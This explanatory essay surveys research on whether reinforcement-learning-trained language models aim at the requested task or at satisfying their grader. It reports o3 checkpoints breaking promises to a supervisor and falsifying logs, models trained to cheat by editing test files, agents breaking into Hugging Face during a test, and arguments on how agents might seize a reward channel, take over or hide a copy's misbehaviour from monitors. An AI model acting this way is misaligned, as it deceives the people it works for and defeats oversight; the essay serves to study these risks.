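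The experiment is a limited test of that idea. Nearly all the training environments involved software engineering, and Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the tasks may have been too similar or the training too short. They also applied a slight penalty for long answers, which may have discouraged the models from exploring. *Physics of RL* sets aside such penalties when it claims that reasoning about reward is always fit. Cheating also doesn't directly measure p, since a model can repeat a familiar exploit without thinking about its grader. Kimi never said explicitly that it was going to cheat.

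Højmark and colleagues found signs that models trained to cheat learn more than a set of exploits. They took the same two base models and tested versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. These versions were more likely than the originals to adopt a coding style they believed the grader preferred, such as a particular kind of loop, even though the style had nothing to do with the exploits they had learned. The increases were clearest on short programming problems, so the result doesn't show how far the tendency would transfer to other kinds of work.

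The rise in reward-seeking during o3's training also fits the toy model's prediction, but it was measured in a single run, without varying the number of environments. More training on the same tasks could have produced the same rise. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to hold total training fixed and spread it over different numbers of environments, with equally reliable graders in each.

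## Completing the task or satisfying the grader

In every environment with a reliable grader, an agent can earn reward by doing what the request asks or by doing whatever satisfies the grader. Both rules are invariants, so an agent that keeps only what stays the same could keep either one. Reward favors one rule over the other only in episodes where the grader errs.

### What grader errors are worth

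Suppose one agent in the rooms tries to fetch the requested object, and another tries to make the checker output 1. In a share u of the episodes, fetching earns nothing, either because the agent can't manage it or because the checker rejects a correct delivery. In a fraction φ of those episodes, some other behavior would make the checker output 1. The second agent also misjudges the checker now and then, and in a share w of all episodes this loses it a reward that fetching would have earned. The average rewards are

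J_fetch = 1 − u

J_checker = 1 − u + uφ − w

| Situation | u | φ | w | Fetching | Aiming at the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate checker, easy tasks | 0 | – | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| An agent can fool the checker in 2% of episodes | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Hard tasks, and an agent can fake one failure in five | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| As in the 2% case, but the agent sometimes misreads the checker | 0.02 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

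In the 2% case, both agents get the same reward in 98 of 100 episodes, so the whole advantage comes from the other two. If the checker is accurate and the agents never misjudge it, reward doesn't favor either rule, and other factors decide between them.

Hard tasks widen the difference, because an agent that fails half the time has many more chances to pass off a failure as a success. Automatic curricula often pick tasks at the edge of an agent's ability, which keeps u high. Misjudging the checker narrows the difference and can eliminate it. Developers can also remove the conflict by telling the model during training that an exploit is allowed (*inoculation prompting*), since fooling the checker then doesn't go against the request.

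Reasoning about the grader can increase an agent's reward even in training where nobody finds a hack. Suppose the request is "bring a cup", the room contains a red cup and a blue one, and the checker mistakenly accepts only the blue one. An agent that only tries to fulfill the request will sometimes bring the red cup and earn 0. An agent that works out what the checker accepts will bring the blue one, which also fulfills the request and so doesn't look like cheating. Coding tasks with hidden tests presumably contain many such cases, because tests can check details that the instructions leave open.

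### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

The simplest way to test which rule a model follows would be to give it a prompt in which completing the task conflicts with satisfying the grader. Højmark and colleagues describe a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 that answered 4 when a prompt asked for a random odd number but also included stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even ones.

Such tests become unreliable once a model suspects it is being tested. In other trials, models sided with the user because they reasoned that the real grader would reward that choice. A model trying to satisfy the grader can then look just like one loyal to the user.

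Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about graders before the test began. They used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, further training on invented news articles, textbooks, memos and other documents written as though some claim were true. They used about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens (word fragments), for each claim. The documents described only what somebody rewards or prefers. They never showed an AI acting on that information, because the model could then have imitated that AI.

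The claims concerned three choices in Python code that have no right answer:

- building a list with a compact expression called a comprehension, or with an explicit loop;
- putting text in double quotes or single quotes;
- catching errors and carrying on, or letting the program stop.

Preferences about these choices could come from four "authorities": the automatic grader that OpenAI uses in training, language model users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law. The law served as a control because a model writing code has little reason to care about it.

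Instilling one belief would not be enough to identify a model's motive. If a model reads that the grader rewards comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, it may have inferred that users want them too, or the documents may just have brought them to mind. In preliminary tests, models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents named. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favored comprehensions and wrote them because it concluded that the leadership must support the law.

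The solution was to train two copies of the same model on mirrored sets of documents. In the first set, the grader G rewards a feature f and a rival authority D prefers its opposite. In the second set, they swap. The measure is

grader gap = rate_f(G rewards f, D prefers not-f) − rate_f(G rewards not-f, D prefers f)

where rate_f is how often a copy's code has the feature. For example, if the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignores both authorities scores zero, and one that follows the rival scores below zero. Both copies read about both styles, so the documents' power to bring a style to mind largely cancels out.

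The measure shows only whether the grader outweighs a particular rival. A third influence that the researchers didn't test, such as OpenAI's written principles for its models, could outweigh both. The documents also described a grader that gives some code higher scores, so the results can't show whether a model aims for the grader's verdict or for the reward recorded during training.

Differences in rates are hard to compare when a feature is already very rare or very common. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore converted each rate R to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), before subtracting. On that scale, a change can still be large when a model's rate starts near 0% or 100%.

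### Models with known preferences

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please in every pairing. On comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader favored it over users by 81 points.

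The method did less well with the version that favored users. On three other sets of coding tasks, this version leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to the original model, which already leaned toward the grader. That is plausible, because the training had moved the gap in the users' direction. But it also makes a positive gap in a single model hard to interpret, since the documents about graders might be more convincing than the others. Changes between versions of one model are safer evidence, because every version gets the same documents.

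Each reported rate comes from a single round of fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated one round five times on a smaller model, with an earlier recipe and largely overlapping documents, the rates differed by at most six points. That is small compared with most of the gaps they report, although independent documents would probably have produced more variation.

### Four checkpoints of one training run

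The main measurement used four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that gave o3 its capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The copies then worked on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets involved dilemmas, such as whether to disable a monitor or falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

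Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favor rose from the early checkpoint to the late one against every rival. The gaps between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little. If training had made the model more responsive to any authority it read about, all six gaps should have grown. (The gap between users and the law probably did grow somewhat, with an estimated probability of 98%.)

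The results vary a good deal around the average. For the four sets of tasks that the researchers also used with other models, the table shows the estimated probability that the grader's advantage was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

| Tasks | Over users | Over leadership | Over European law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Coding that requires a broken promise | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
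| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 17% | 89% | over 99% |
| Programming exercises with tools | 66% | 81% | 60% |
| Average of all 14 sets | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The evidence for a rise is weakest in the exercises with tools, which are the closest of the four to ordinary software work. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The exercises may elicit less reward-seeking, or the models may recall the documents less often during these tasks.

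### Promises and falsified reports

Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure with a choice more relevant to safety than quotation marks. One set of documents claimed that OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task at all costs and that the company's leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards with what the leadership demands.

In the test, an agent can finish a coding task only by using a restricted tool. To get access, it must promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. Each result in the table comes from about 300 attempts.

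| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2.

After reading that the grader rewards completion, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. After reading that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise in 91% of attempts, even though the same documents said the company's leadership wanted the task finished. So its honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded than on what its developer wanted.

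Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about promises made the model think more about keeping them.

In one attempt, chosen as an illustration, the late checkpoint's reasoning included the fact that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. The reasoning then turned to how the task was probably scored and included the point that an honest refusal would fail the unit tests. The checkpoint made the promise and broke it. The gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second test, in which an agent faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

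These results separate the two rules most clearly, because finishing the task conflicts with being honest. But the promise test closely resembles the situations in the documents, so it shows what happens when a belief about the grader is easy to apply. It is less clear how often an agent would apply such a belief in unrelated work.

### Models that had learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues tested two models trained to cheat, both from Redwood Research, that had learned to modify the files containing their tests. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favor over its three rivals, measured on comprehensions in short Python tasks.

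| Model | Original | After training that rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The order of the two models matches Redwood Research's impression that the training had a stronger effect on GPT-OSS-120b, which also reasoned about reward more openly. Kimi K2.5 was less consistent elsewhere, and some of its gaps in the promise-breaking tasks were small or negative.

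The size of the rise for GPT-OSS-120b is good evidence of something broader than a set of tricks, because comprehensions have nothing to do with the exploits. The result for Kimi K2.5 is compatible with a few tricks and a slight general tendency, which is close to what Yudelson and Ivanov concluded about the models they trained.

This also comes closest to testing the arithmetic of grader errors, since the training tasks gave high reward for fooling the grader. But it compares the trained models with the original ones, which had none of this extra training. A third copy, trained for equally long on the same tasks but with tests it could not alter, would show how much of the rise came from the errors and how much from further reinforcement learning of any kind.

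### Other explanations for the rise in o3

A later checkpoint may simply make better use of what it has read. The late o3 checkpoint did mention the documents more often in its reasoning, and among the longest fifth of reasoning samples on the ten dilemma tasks, mentions rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only samples that recalled the documents correctly. The grader's advantage still appeared to grow, with an estimated probability of at least 99.7% against each rival. This check used little data, because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on any dilemma task.

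Other checks were more reassuring. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly. The gap also grew among samples of similar length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

The story about an automatic grader that checks for single quotes is more plausible than the one about a chief executive who regards quotation marks as a matter of core values. If training teaches a model more about how graders work, it might come to believe the grader story more readily. Højmark and colleagues asked the checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents seemed, and the ratings fell slightly for all four authorities by the late checkpoint. They consider this weak evidence, because what a model says about a document may not reflect how far it absorbed the claim.

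A related possibility is that graders are more closely related to coding than users or executives are, so a better programmer thinks of them sooner. Højmark and colleagues suggest pitting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is even more closely related to coding, but have not yet done so.

The rise fits the invariance argument, but the evidence has the same limits as the toy model in *Physics of RL*. It comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't vary the number of environments. Persistent grader errors in a few tasks could also have caused the rise. We can't tell how much reward separated the two rules, because no published figure shows how often the graders in this run erred. The released o3 also went through further training.

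Results from GPT-OSS-120b hint at the effect of that further training. The released model's training included safety work, but it still favored the grader by 33 points on comprehensions before anyone trained it to cheat.

### Unprompted reasoning about graders

Researchers have also looked for reasoning about graders that arises without any change to a model's beliefs. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, studies the same o3 run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya define metagaming as reasoning about scoring or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run after the agent submits its code.

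Metagaming increased during the capabilities training in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests but stayed at zero in the engineering tasks. Thinking about scoring therefore spread to more kinds of tasks than the suspicion of being tested for good behavior. In one test, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed roughly the same length. OpenAI reports similar increases in more recent training runs, so the trend isn't limited to o3.

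The model's reasoning also changed with its incentives. In one test, the model read that a score *above* a threshold would block its release, and its remarks about the evaluation increased greatly over training. In another version, a score *below* the threshold would block release, and there was no such increase. If training had made these remarks a general verbal habit, they would have increased in both versions.

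According to OpenAI, successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments during this part of the run. That is hard to explain if reasoning about graders spreads only because it leads to cheating. Perhaps a very small share of successful hacks is enough to spread it, or the researchers' monitoring missed some. The reasoning may also help without cheating, as in the case of the two cups, where thinking about the checker helps an agent choose between acceptable ways of doing the task.

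Later training changed metagaming in different ways in different tests. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released o3.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
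| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The large drop in log falsification is encouraging if the model stopped thinking about graders and became honest for its own reasons, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether that happened or the model only stopped writing such thoughts down. Metagaming appears to be very rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies.

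Critics object that the concept draws an artificial distinction. A language model receives only text, so to understand a request it has to consider who wrote it and why. If a task looks like an exam, guessing what the examiner wanted may be the best available way to do what was asked. The same sentence in a model's reasoning can therefore fit either of the two rules. Højmark and colleagues similarly distinguish thinking about oversight from trying to satisfy the grader, since a model might think about oversight at length and then ignore what the grader rewards.

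Reward-seeking can also be absent from written reasoning. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit reward-seeking, with the conflict stated in the prompt, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Both rates were nearly the same for the two checkpoints, so these tests would not have revealed the rise found with the mirrored copies.

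Anthropic has looked for the same thing inside its models. According to Højmark and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a safety report that accompanies the model) describes a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt said nothing about grading and the model wrote nothing about it. The system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model internally distinguishes environments that are easy to exploit from those that are not, and that both this distinction and the model's unspoken reasoning about graders became stronger during training.

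Anthropic then suppressed the internal representation of the grader, and Fable 5 earned less reward. This shows that awareness of the grader affected the model's behavior, which a monitor alone could not establish. Suppression mostly changed habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, with no marked increase in misaligned behavior. So far, the awareness seems to have raised reward mainly through those habits. The card also reports that the representation was less active in deployment.

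More serious behavior can have a similar aim. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### Habits and ordinary requests

Like the accidental writes to the log, some cheating is a habit that doesn't require any concept of a grader. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped.

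One sign of a habit is that it persists after the reason for it is gone. A model sometimes keeps using a turn of phrase after users repeatedly say they dislike it. If a grader once rewarded the phrase, the model now seems to produce it automatically, since a model trying to please whoever judges its answers should have stopped. The contrastive measurement instead tests for behavior that changes when the model's beliefs about the grader change. A model can have both kinds of behavior, so an 86-point gap doesn't show that all its hacks come from reasoning about its grader.

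Models also often do what they were asked when they could do otherwise. Even in the tests that Højmark and colleagues built to elicit reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints took an action aimed at the grader in fewer than half of the transcripts. In Yudelson and Ivanov's maze task, models rarely exploited the reward function.

How often newer models cheat depends heavily on the setting. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. People who use recent models for everyday programming give conflicting accounts. Some say they have never seen one cheat, while others report leaving agents to work alone for hours and coming back to find disabled tests and hardcoded answers.

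These accounts are anecdotes, and many everyday tasks can't show which of the two rules an agent follows. If someone asks for advice on how to organize a program, there is no hidden test to read or answer to copy, so giving good advice is the best an agent can do under either rule.

A real difference between settings would still count against the simplest version of the invariance argument, in which the agent learns one rule and applies it everywhere. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. For example, a model might try to please the user in conversation but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training environments. Ordinary training allows this whenever prompts reveal the kind of task. Trying to satisfy the grader would then be one more local habit, limited to settings where the model expects to be graded.

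## Which link between the finished task and the recorded reward becomes the goal

"Satisfying the grader" can mean several things. The o3 checkpoints that sided with the grader could have been aiming for its verdict, for the reward recorded in training, or for whatever would preserve their own tendencies in later versions. These are different links in the causal chain that starts with a finished task, and an agent could adopt any of them as its goal.

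### From the cup to the released model

In the rooms, the chain has six links. The last column gives a shortcut, which is a way to reach a link without the one before it.

| Link | In the rooms | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The cup is on the marked spot | – |
| State the checker reads | The cup's sticker is on the marked spot | Move the sticker without the cup |
| Verdict | The checker outputs 1 | Edit the checker script |
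| Record | The log reads 1 | Write to the log |
| Weight update | Training strengthens what the agent did | Overwrite the number after the training program reads it |
| Deployment | Developers keep this version and release it | Impress the developers in a final review |

Links near the recorded reward are *proximal* and links far from it are *distal*, so the cup on the marked spot is the most distal link before the record.

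While the equipment works, the first four links occur together in every successful episode. A search for invariants can't rank them, because a rule based on any one of them fits every room equally well. The last two links are the update, which the agent can't observe during an episode, and the developers' choice of a version to release, which may happen only once, after millions of episodes. An agent could aim at either of these only by reasoning about what happens to it later.

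When two links give different results, training favors the one that matches the recorded reward. If the sticker falls off the cup, moving the sticker earns a 1 and delivering the cup earns a 0. If the log misses a correct delivery, the delivery earns nothing. Developers who catch a trick can change the entry to 0, which makes the cup a better guide to reward than the sticker. But an agent that aims at the final log entry loses no reward in any of these cases, because training uses that entry.

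### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne based an argument about very capable agents on this asymmetry in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022). Cohen explains it in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1, which is an accurate measure of how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

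The agent has to learn what its reward depends on. In the *distal model*, reward equals the number on the box. In the *proximal model*, it equals the number the camera sees. As long as nothing has come between the camera and the box, both models give the same probability to every reward the agent has received. By Bayes' rule,

P(proximal | data) / P(distal | data) = P(proximal) / P(distal)

More data of the same kind do not change the ratio. The agent could tell the models apart by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would have to match the number on the paper, because its algorithm treats whatever number comes through the camera as reward. This result would refute the distal model.

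Cohen's conclusion is that a sufficiently advanced agent would run some such test, adopt a proximal model and then try to secure permanent control over what the camera sees. That requires six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person does. Cohen's example is a player that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games and has to work out early what scores points.
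2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the models costs little compared with what the agent could gain.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough to include some way of taking lasting control of the reward channel, even against human resistance.
6. An agent much more capable than its opponents will beat them if winning is possible.

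The second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose an agent in the rooms gives the proximal model a probability of 1%. Testing it costs one failed delivery, and if the model is correct, exploiting the checker will raise the agent's success rate by two percentage points. The test pays for itself if

0.01 × 0.02 × T > 1

where T is the number of episodes left. It is worthwhile with more than about 5,000 episodes to go, but not with five. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of one in a billion, T has to exceed 50 billion.

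The last two assumptions make tampering catastrophic. An agent that only covered the camera would soon lose its reward, because people would switch it off. According to Cohen, an agent with a long horizon would keep using resources to make the channel slightly safer, even if that only reduced the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. People couldn't grow food with the energy it used to guard the channel. The Decoder, in an article about the paper for general readers, reports the conclusion that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

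### Objections to the argument

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for a chess program. The model "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than one in which a computer on Earth simulates the game and issues the reward, so the program would have no reason to test the second model. It is also hard to see how chess moves could test it. But an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers to do its work needs little extra to represent the proximal model.

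One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera with a sheet of paper a few times during training, to teach the agent that such readings don't count. Cohen replied that the developers would need a way to mark those readings as false, such as a button, and that the agent could then adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button". No finite list of exceptions refutes the proximal model, but each one makes it more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough exceptions could make an agent disregard it.

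Turner and Ringer's objection that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal applies to the argument's starting point. Cohen answered that "reward" here means any observation that the agent's algorithm treats as evidence about its goal. An agent that has to succeed at one unfamiliar game after another needs such an observation, and the agent can interfere with whatever physical process delivers it. This answer is good for meta-learners, which do no better than chance on bandit problems without their rewards, but weaker for a model that never sees its reward and is given clear requests. Cohen concedes that a narrowly trained system can do well without reasoning about what it is supposed to achieve.

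The sphere-visiting agent, which ignored its visible penalties, is difficult for either side to use as evidence. Cohen regards goal misgeneralization as a failure to consider enough hypotheses, and expects that failure to limit how capable an agent can become. If Cohen is right, we can learn little about advanced agents from experiments on small ones, and the prediction is hard to test before advanced agents exist.

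Cohen also responds to the comparison with evolution, which left people with many aims besides having descendants. Natural selection could not prepare people for sperm banks before they existed. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate a situation in which a proxy fails and correct the policy before that situation arises. This is a reason to expect future agents to have fewer leftover motives, but only if developers train them this way.

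A different reply is to change what the agent optimizes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed design principles that would remove an agent's incentive to tamper. For example, an agent could judge every plan by the reward function it has now. It would then gain nothing by rewriting the checker script, because the current script would still count an undelivered cup as a failure. Moving the sticker would still work, because it gives the current script false input, so that problem needs a separate solution.

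Cohen's own proposals work by breaking one of the assumptions. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has no time to make up the reward it loses by running a test. But a short horizon isn't necessarily safe. If an agent optimizes reward until an hourly timer rings, and it could disable the timer in an hour and a half, Cohen would want to be sure that it couldn't do so within an hour.

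Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish which link becomes the goal. The sheet of paper rules out the box, but the goal could still be the number the camera sees, the signal in a wire or the value in a memory cell. When an interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't just overwrite its own memory, Cohen said that it might, but that it would also need to stop people from undoing the change. The dangerous part of the behavior would be the same for all of these goals.

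### Varieties of fitness-seeking

Redwood Research described several kinds of fitness-seekers, which aim at different late links in the chain, and how each would behave in a January 2026 essay. The cases are deliberately idealized, and real models would probably mix several motives.

The best-known variant seeks *reward on the episode*, where an episode is the set of actions that share a reward. Even this goal can refer to more than one link. An agent that wanted the reward used in the weight update would exploit a bug that let it overwrite that number, even if the tests still failed and the logged reward stayed low. An agent that wanted a high number in the log would have no reason to exploit that bug.

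A *return-on-the-action* seeker cares only about what will reinforce its current action. In basic policy-gradient training, that is the return

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action then has a return equal to that reward, so this agent behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the episode. The two differ if training treats actions separately, for instance by adding a developer's approval to the return of each one.

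The third main variant, the *deployment influence-seeker*, wants to be the system that does the work after release, and would give up reward to get there. Some training algorithms can favor this variant because they limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20%. Past that limit, a higher return adds no further reinforcement, so an agent that gambles on enormous returns gains less influence than one that aims at influence directly.

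Redwood Research suggests using *honest tests* to distinguish these variants. Developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its weights and training in an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. Developers could also ask a model to monitor a copy of itself.

| Variant | In an honest test | Monitoring a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Takes the reward, if it trusts the offer | Probably reports misbehavior, since only its own reward matters to it |
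| Return on the action | Probably takes the reward too | Probably reports misbehavior |
| Deployment influence | Declines, to avoid withdrawal | May hide misbehavior that could get both copies withdrawn |

The predictions about reward-seekers depend heavily on whether the model trusts the developers, because it may suspect that they will interrupt the test and train against whatever it does. The monitoring result also holds only while developers can recognize an attack once someone reports it, since otherwise reporting may earn no reward.

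The risk of a takeover depends on how much an agent can do before the outcome it wants is decided. A reward-seeker that gets its reward after building one piece of software has little time to seize control. If it regards its whole deployment as a single episode, taking over becomes a more plausible way to secure the reward. A single action is usually too short for a takeover, so return-on-the-action seekers may be safer, unless the agent cooperates with itself across actions. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that developers could satisfy many fitness-seekers with few resources, by giving them the reward they want. An influence-seeker that wants to do the most important work is harder to satisfy this way.

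If developers test models with honest offers of reward and remove every model that accepts, they would leave the influence-seekers in place. They might also teach a reward-seeker to disbelieve honest offers. Faulty checkers can shift an agent's goal from the task toward the recorded reward, and such tests can then shift it from the recorded reward toward deployment.

### What a frog's eye detects

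Philosophers of mind have worked on a closely related problem since the 1980s. A frog flicks its tongue at small dark things that move past. In a pond, the visual state that triggers this movement is usually caused by a fly. But the state also correlates with a dark moving speck and a pattern of light on the retina, so it is unclear which of the three it represents. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* describes the same difficulty with a snake and the snake-shaped impression it leaves on the retina. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, this kind of indeterminacy did much to create the impression that scientific accounts of representation might be doomed. The question also arises for goals, because a desire for chocolate has to be about chocolate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out.

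Saying that a state represents whatever causes it doesn't help, because of the *disjunction problem*, which *Covariance II* explains. Things other than cats sometimes cause a creature to think "cat", so on this theory the thought would mean "cat, or anything else that causes this thought" and could never be mistaken.

Dretske addressed both difficulties in "Misrepresentation" (1986) by asking what a state has the *function* of indicating. Feser (2010) illustrates this with Dretske's example of a doorbell. When a faulty doorbell rings, the sound is a natural sign only that current is flowing in the circuit. The ring still has the functional meaning that someone is at the button, but the people who installed the doorbell gave it that function. For an animal's states to have functional meaning of their own, they would need a function that nobody assigned to them.

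That still leaves several candidates. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them toward magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-poor water they need to survive. The magnets' function could be to indicate oxygen-poor water or just the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske thought the bacterium was too simple to settle this.

Suppose instead that an animal can recognize a predator by sight, smell or sound, and that all three lead to the same internal state. The smell or the sound is sometimes missing. The predator is the only cause present every time, so Dretske proposed that the state represents the predator. This reasoning uses premise 2 of the invariance argument, that training discards what varies, and here the premise favors the *distal* cause.

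Dretske saw a gap in this reasoning. On every occasion, "this sight, this smell or this sound" is also present, so the state could represent that list of signs instead of the predator. His reply is that an animal that can learn new signs of the predator has no fixed list. The signs change over its lifetime, but they still indicate the predator. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that this appeal to learning still fails to explain how a state could misrepresent anything. Garson notes that a central part of Schulte's newer solution is only a more restrictive version of Dretske's.

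The argument counts against some proximal goals in the rooms example. If one checker looks for a sticker, another weighs the object and a third compares photographs, every success still involves a delivered cup, but not always a sticker on the marked spot. Developers can vary the checkers to produce this effect.

The analogy fails further along the chain, where the routes meet again. Every checker writes its result to the same log, so the 1 in the log is as constant as the cup. In the animal, the routes meet at the internal state itself, which is not a serious candidate for what that state represents, but the agent's log is part of the world and could become a goal. Varying the routes therefore rules out the links in the middle as goals, but not the finished task or the recorded reward.

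Dretske's reply to the disjunction problem is also less useful here, because an agent that can figure out how each new checker works doesn't need a fixed list either. It can aim at "whatever this checker accepts", which covers new checkers as easily as "the requested cup" covers new rooms.

A rival theory, in Papineau's *Teleosemantics*, leads to the opposite conclusion. In this theory, the behavior of whoever receives a signal determines what the signal represents. Monkeys that hear a leopard alarm run into trees, so the call is true when running into trees would help them survive. If reward takes the place of survival for a trained agent, its internal signals would represent the conditions in which its behavior earns reward. With a loose sticker, those conditions concern the sticker. We can't predict what a network will do by choosing between the two theories, but comparing them shows that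 the same training history can support either description.

### What could break the tie

Simplicity might decide which link becomes the goal. Suppose a learner halves its initial confidence in a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the proximal model takes ten more bits than the distal one, the initial odds against it are about 1,000 to 1. With a 30-bit difference, they are about a billion to 1, and a test in the earlier example would be worthwhile only if more than about 50 billion episodes remained. A small difference in description length can therefore decide the outcome, but nobody knows how to measure that difference inside a network, and gradient descent need not weigh hypotheses this way. Redwood Research's simplicity argument is a reason to expect one widely applicable goal rather than many local ones, but it doesn't settle whether that goal would be reward on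 the episode, return on the action or influence.

What counts as simple also depends on the concepts an agent already has. A network that has only ever needed to find cups has no simple way to represent a log, whereas a language model has learned about logs, graders and product releases from text. Redwood Research sees a weakness in these later concepts, because "reward" and "influence" are hard to apply in many situations far from training. A very capable agent that reflected on them might replace them with something else.

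The most direct evidence would come from episodes in which an agent can produce a later link without the earlier ones. Researchers could put a trained agent in four rooms, each with one shortcut from the first table: moving the sticker, editing the script, writing to the log, or overwriting the number used in the update. If the shortcuts are easier than delivering the cup, the agent should take those that lead to its goal and ignore those that only affect later links. An agent that wants the checker's verdict would take only the first two, and one that wants a high number in the log would take the first three.

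The test would not detect an agent that wants to remain in use. Such an agent would expect developers to withdraw a version that tampers, so it would deliver the cup in all four rooms if it suspected that anyone was watching. Its results would be the same as those of an agent that only wants to fetch cups.

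## What pretrained language models bring to the training

In the invariance argument, the learner starts blank and gets all its goals from the environments it trains in. The maze and game agents came close to that, but a language model does not. By the time reinforcement learning begins, it has learned from text what tasks, users and graders are, and its developers have usually trained it to act as a helpful assistant. When a user asks it to repair a program, it could write the same correct repair because the user wants it, because hidden tests will probably run, or because assistants in its training text make such repairs.

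All of these motives earn the same reward, so which one training strengthens can depend on how common each was at the start.

### Why the likelier motive gains

Geodesic, a safety research group in Cambridge, England, published a toy model of this effect in July 2026. An agent chooses among a few options. Each option i has a score θᵢ, earns a reward rᵢ and comes up with probability

πᵢ = e^(θᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(θⱼ)

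This formula, a softmax, turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward r̄, each score changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

An option gains if it earns more than the average, and it gains faster the more often the agent picks it.

Suppose options 1 and 2 earn the same top reward, r*, and a third option earns less. Because ln(π₁/π₂) equals θ₁ − θ₂,

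d/dt ln(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(r* − r̄)
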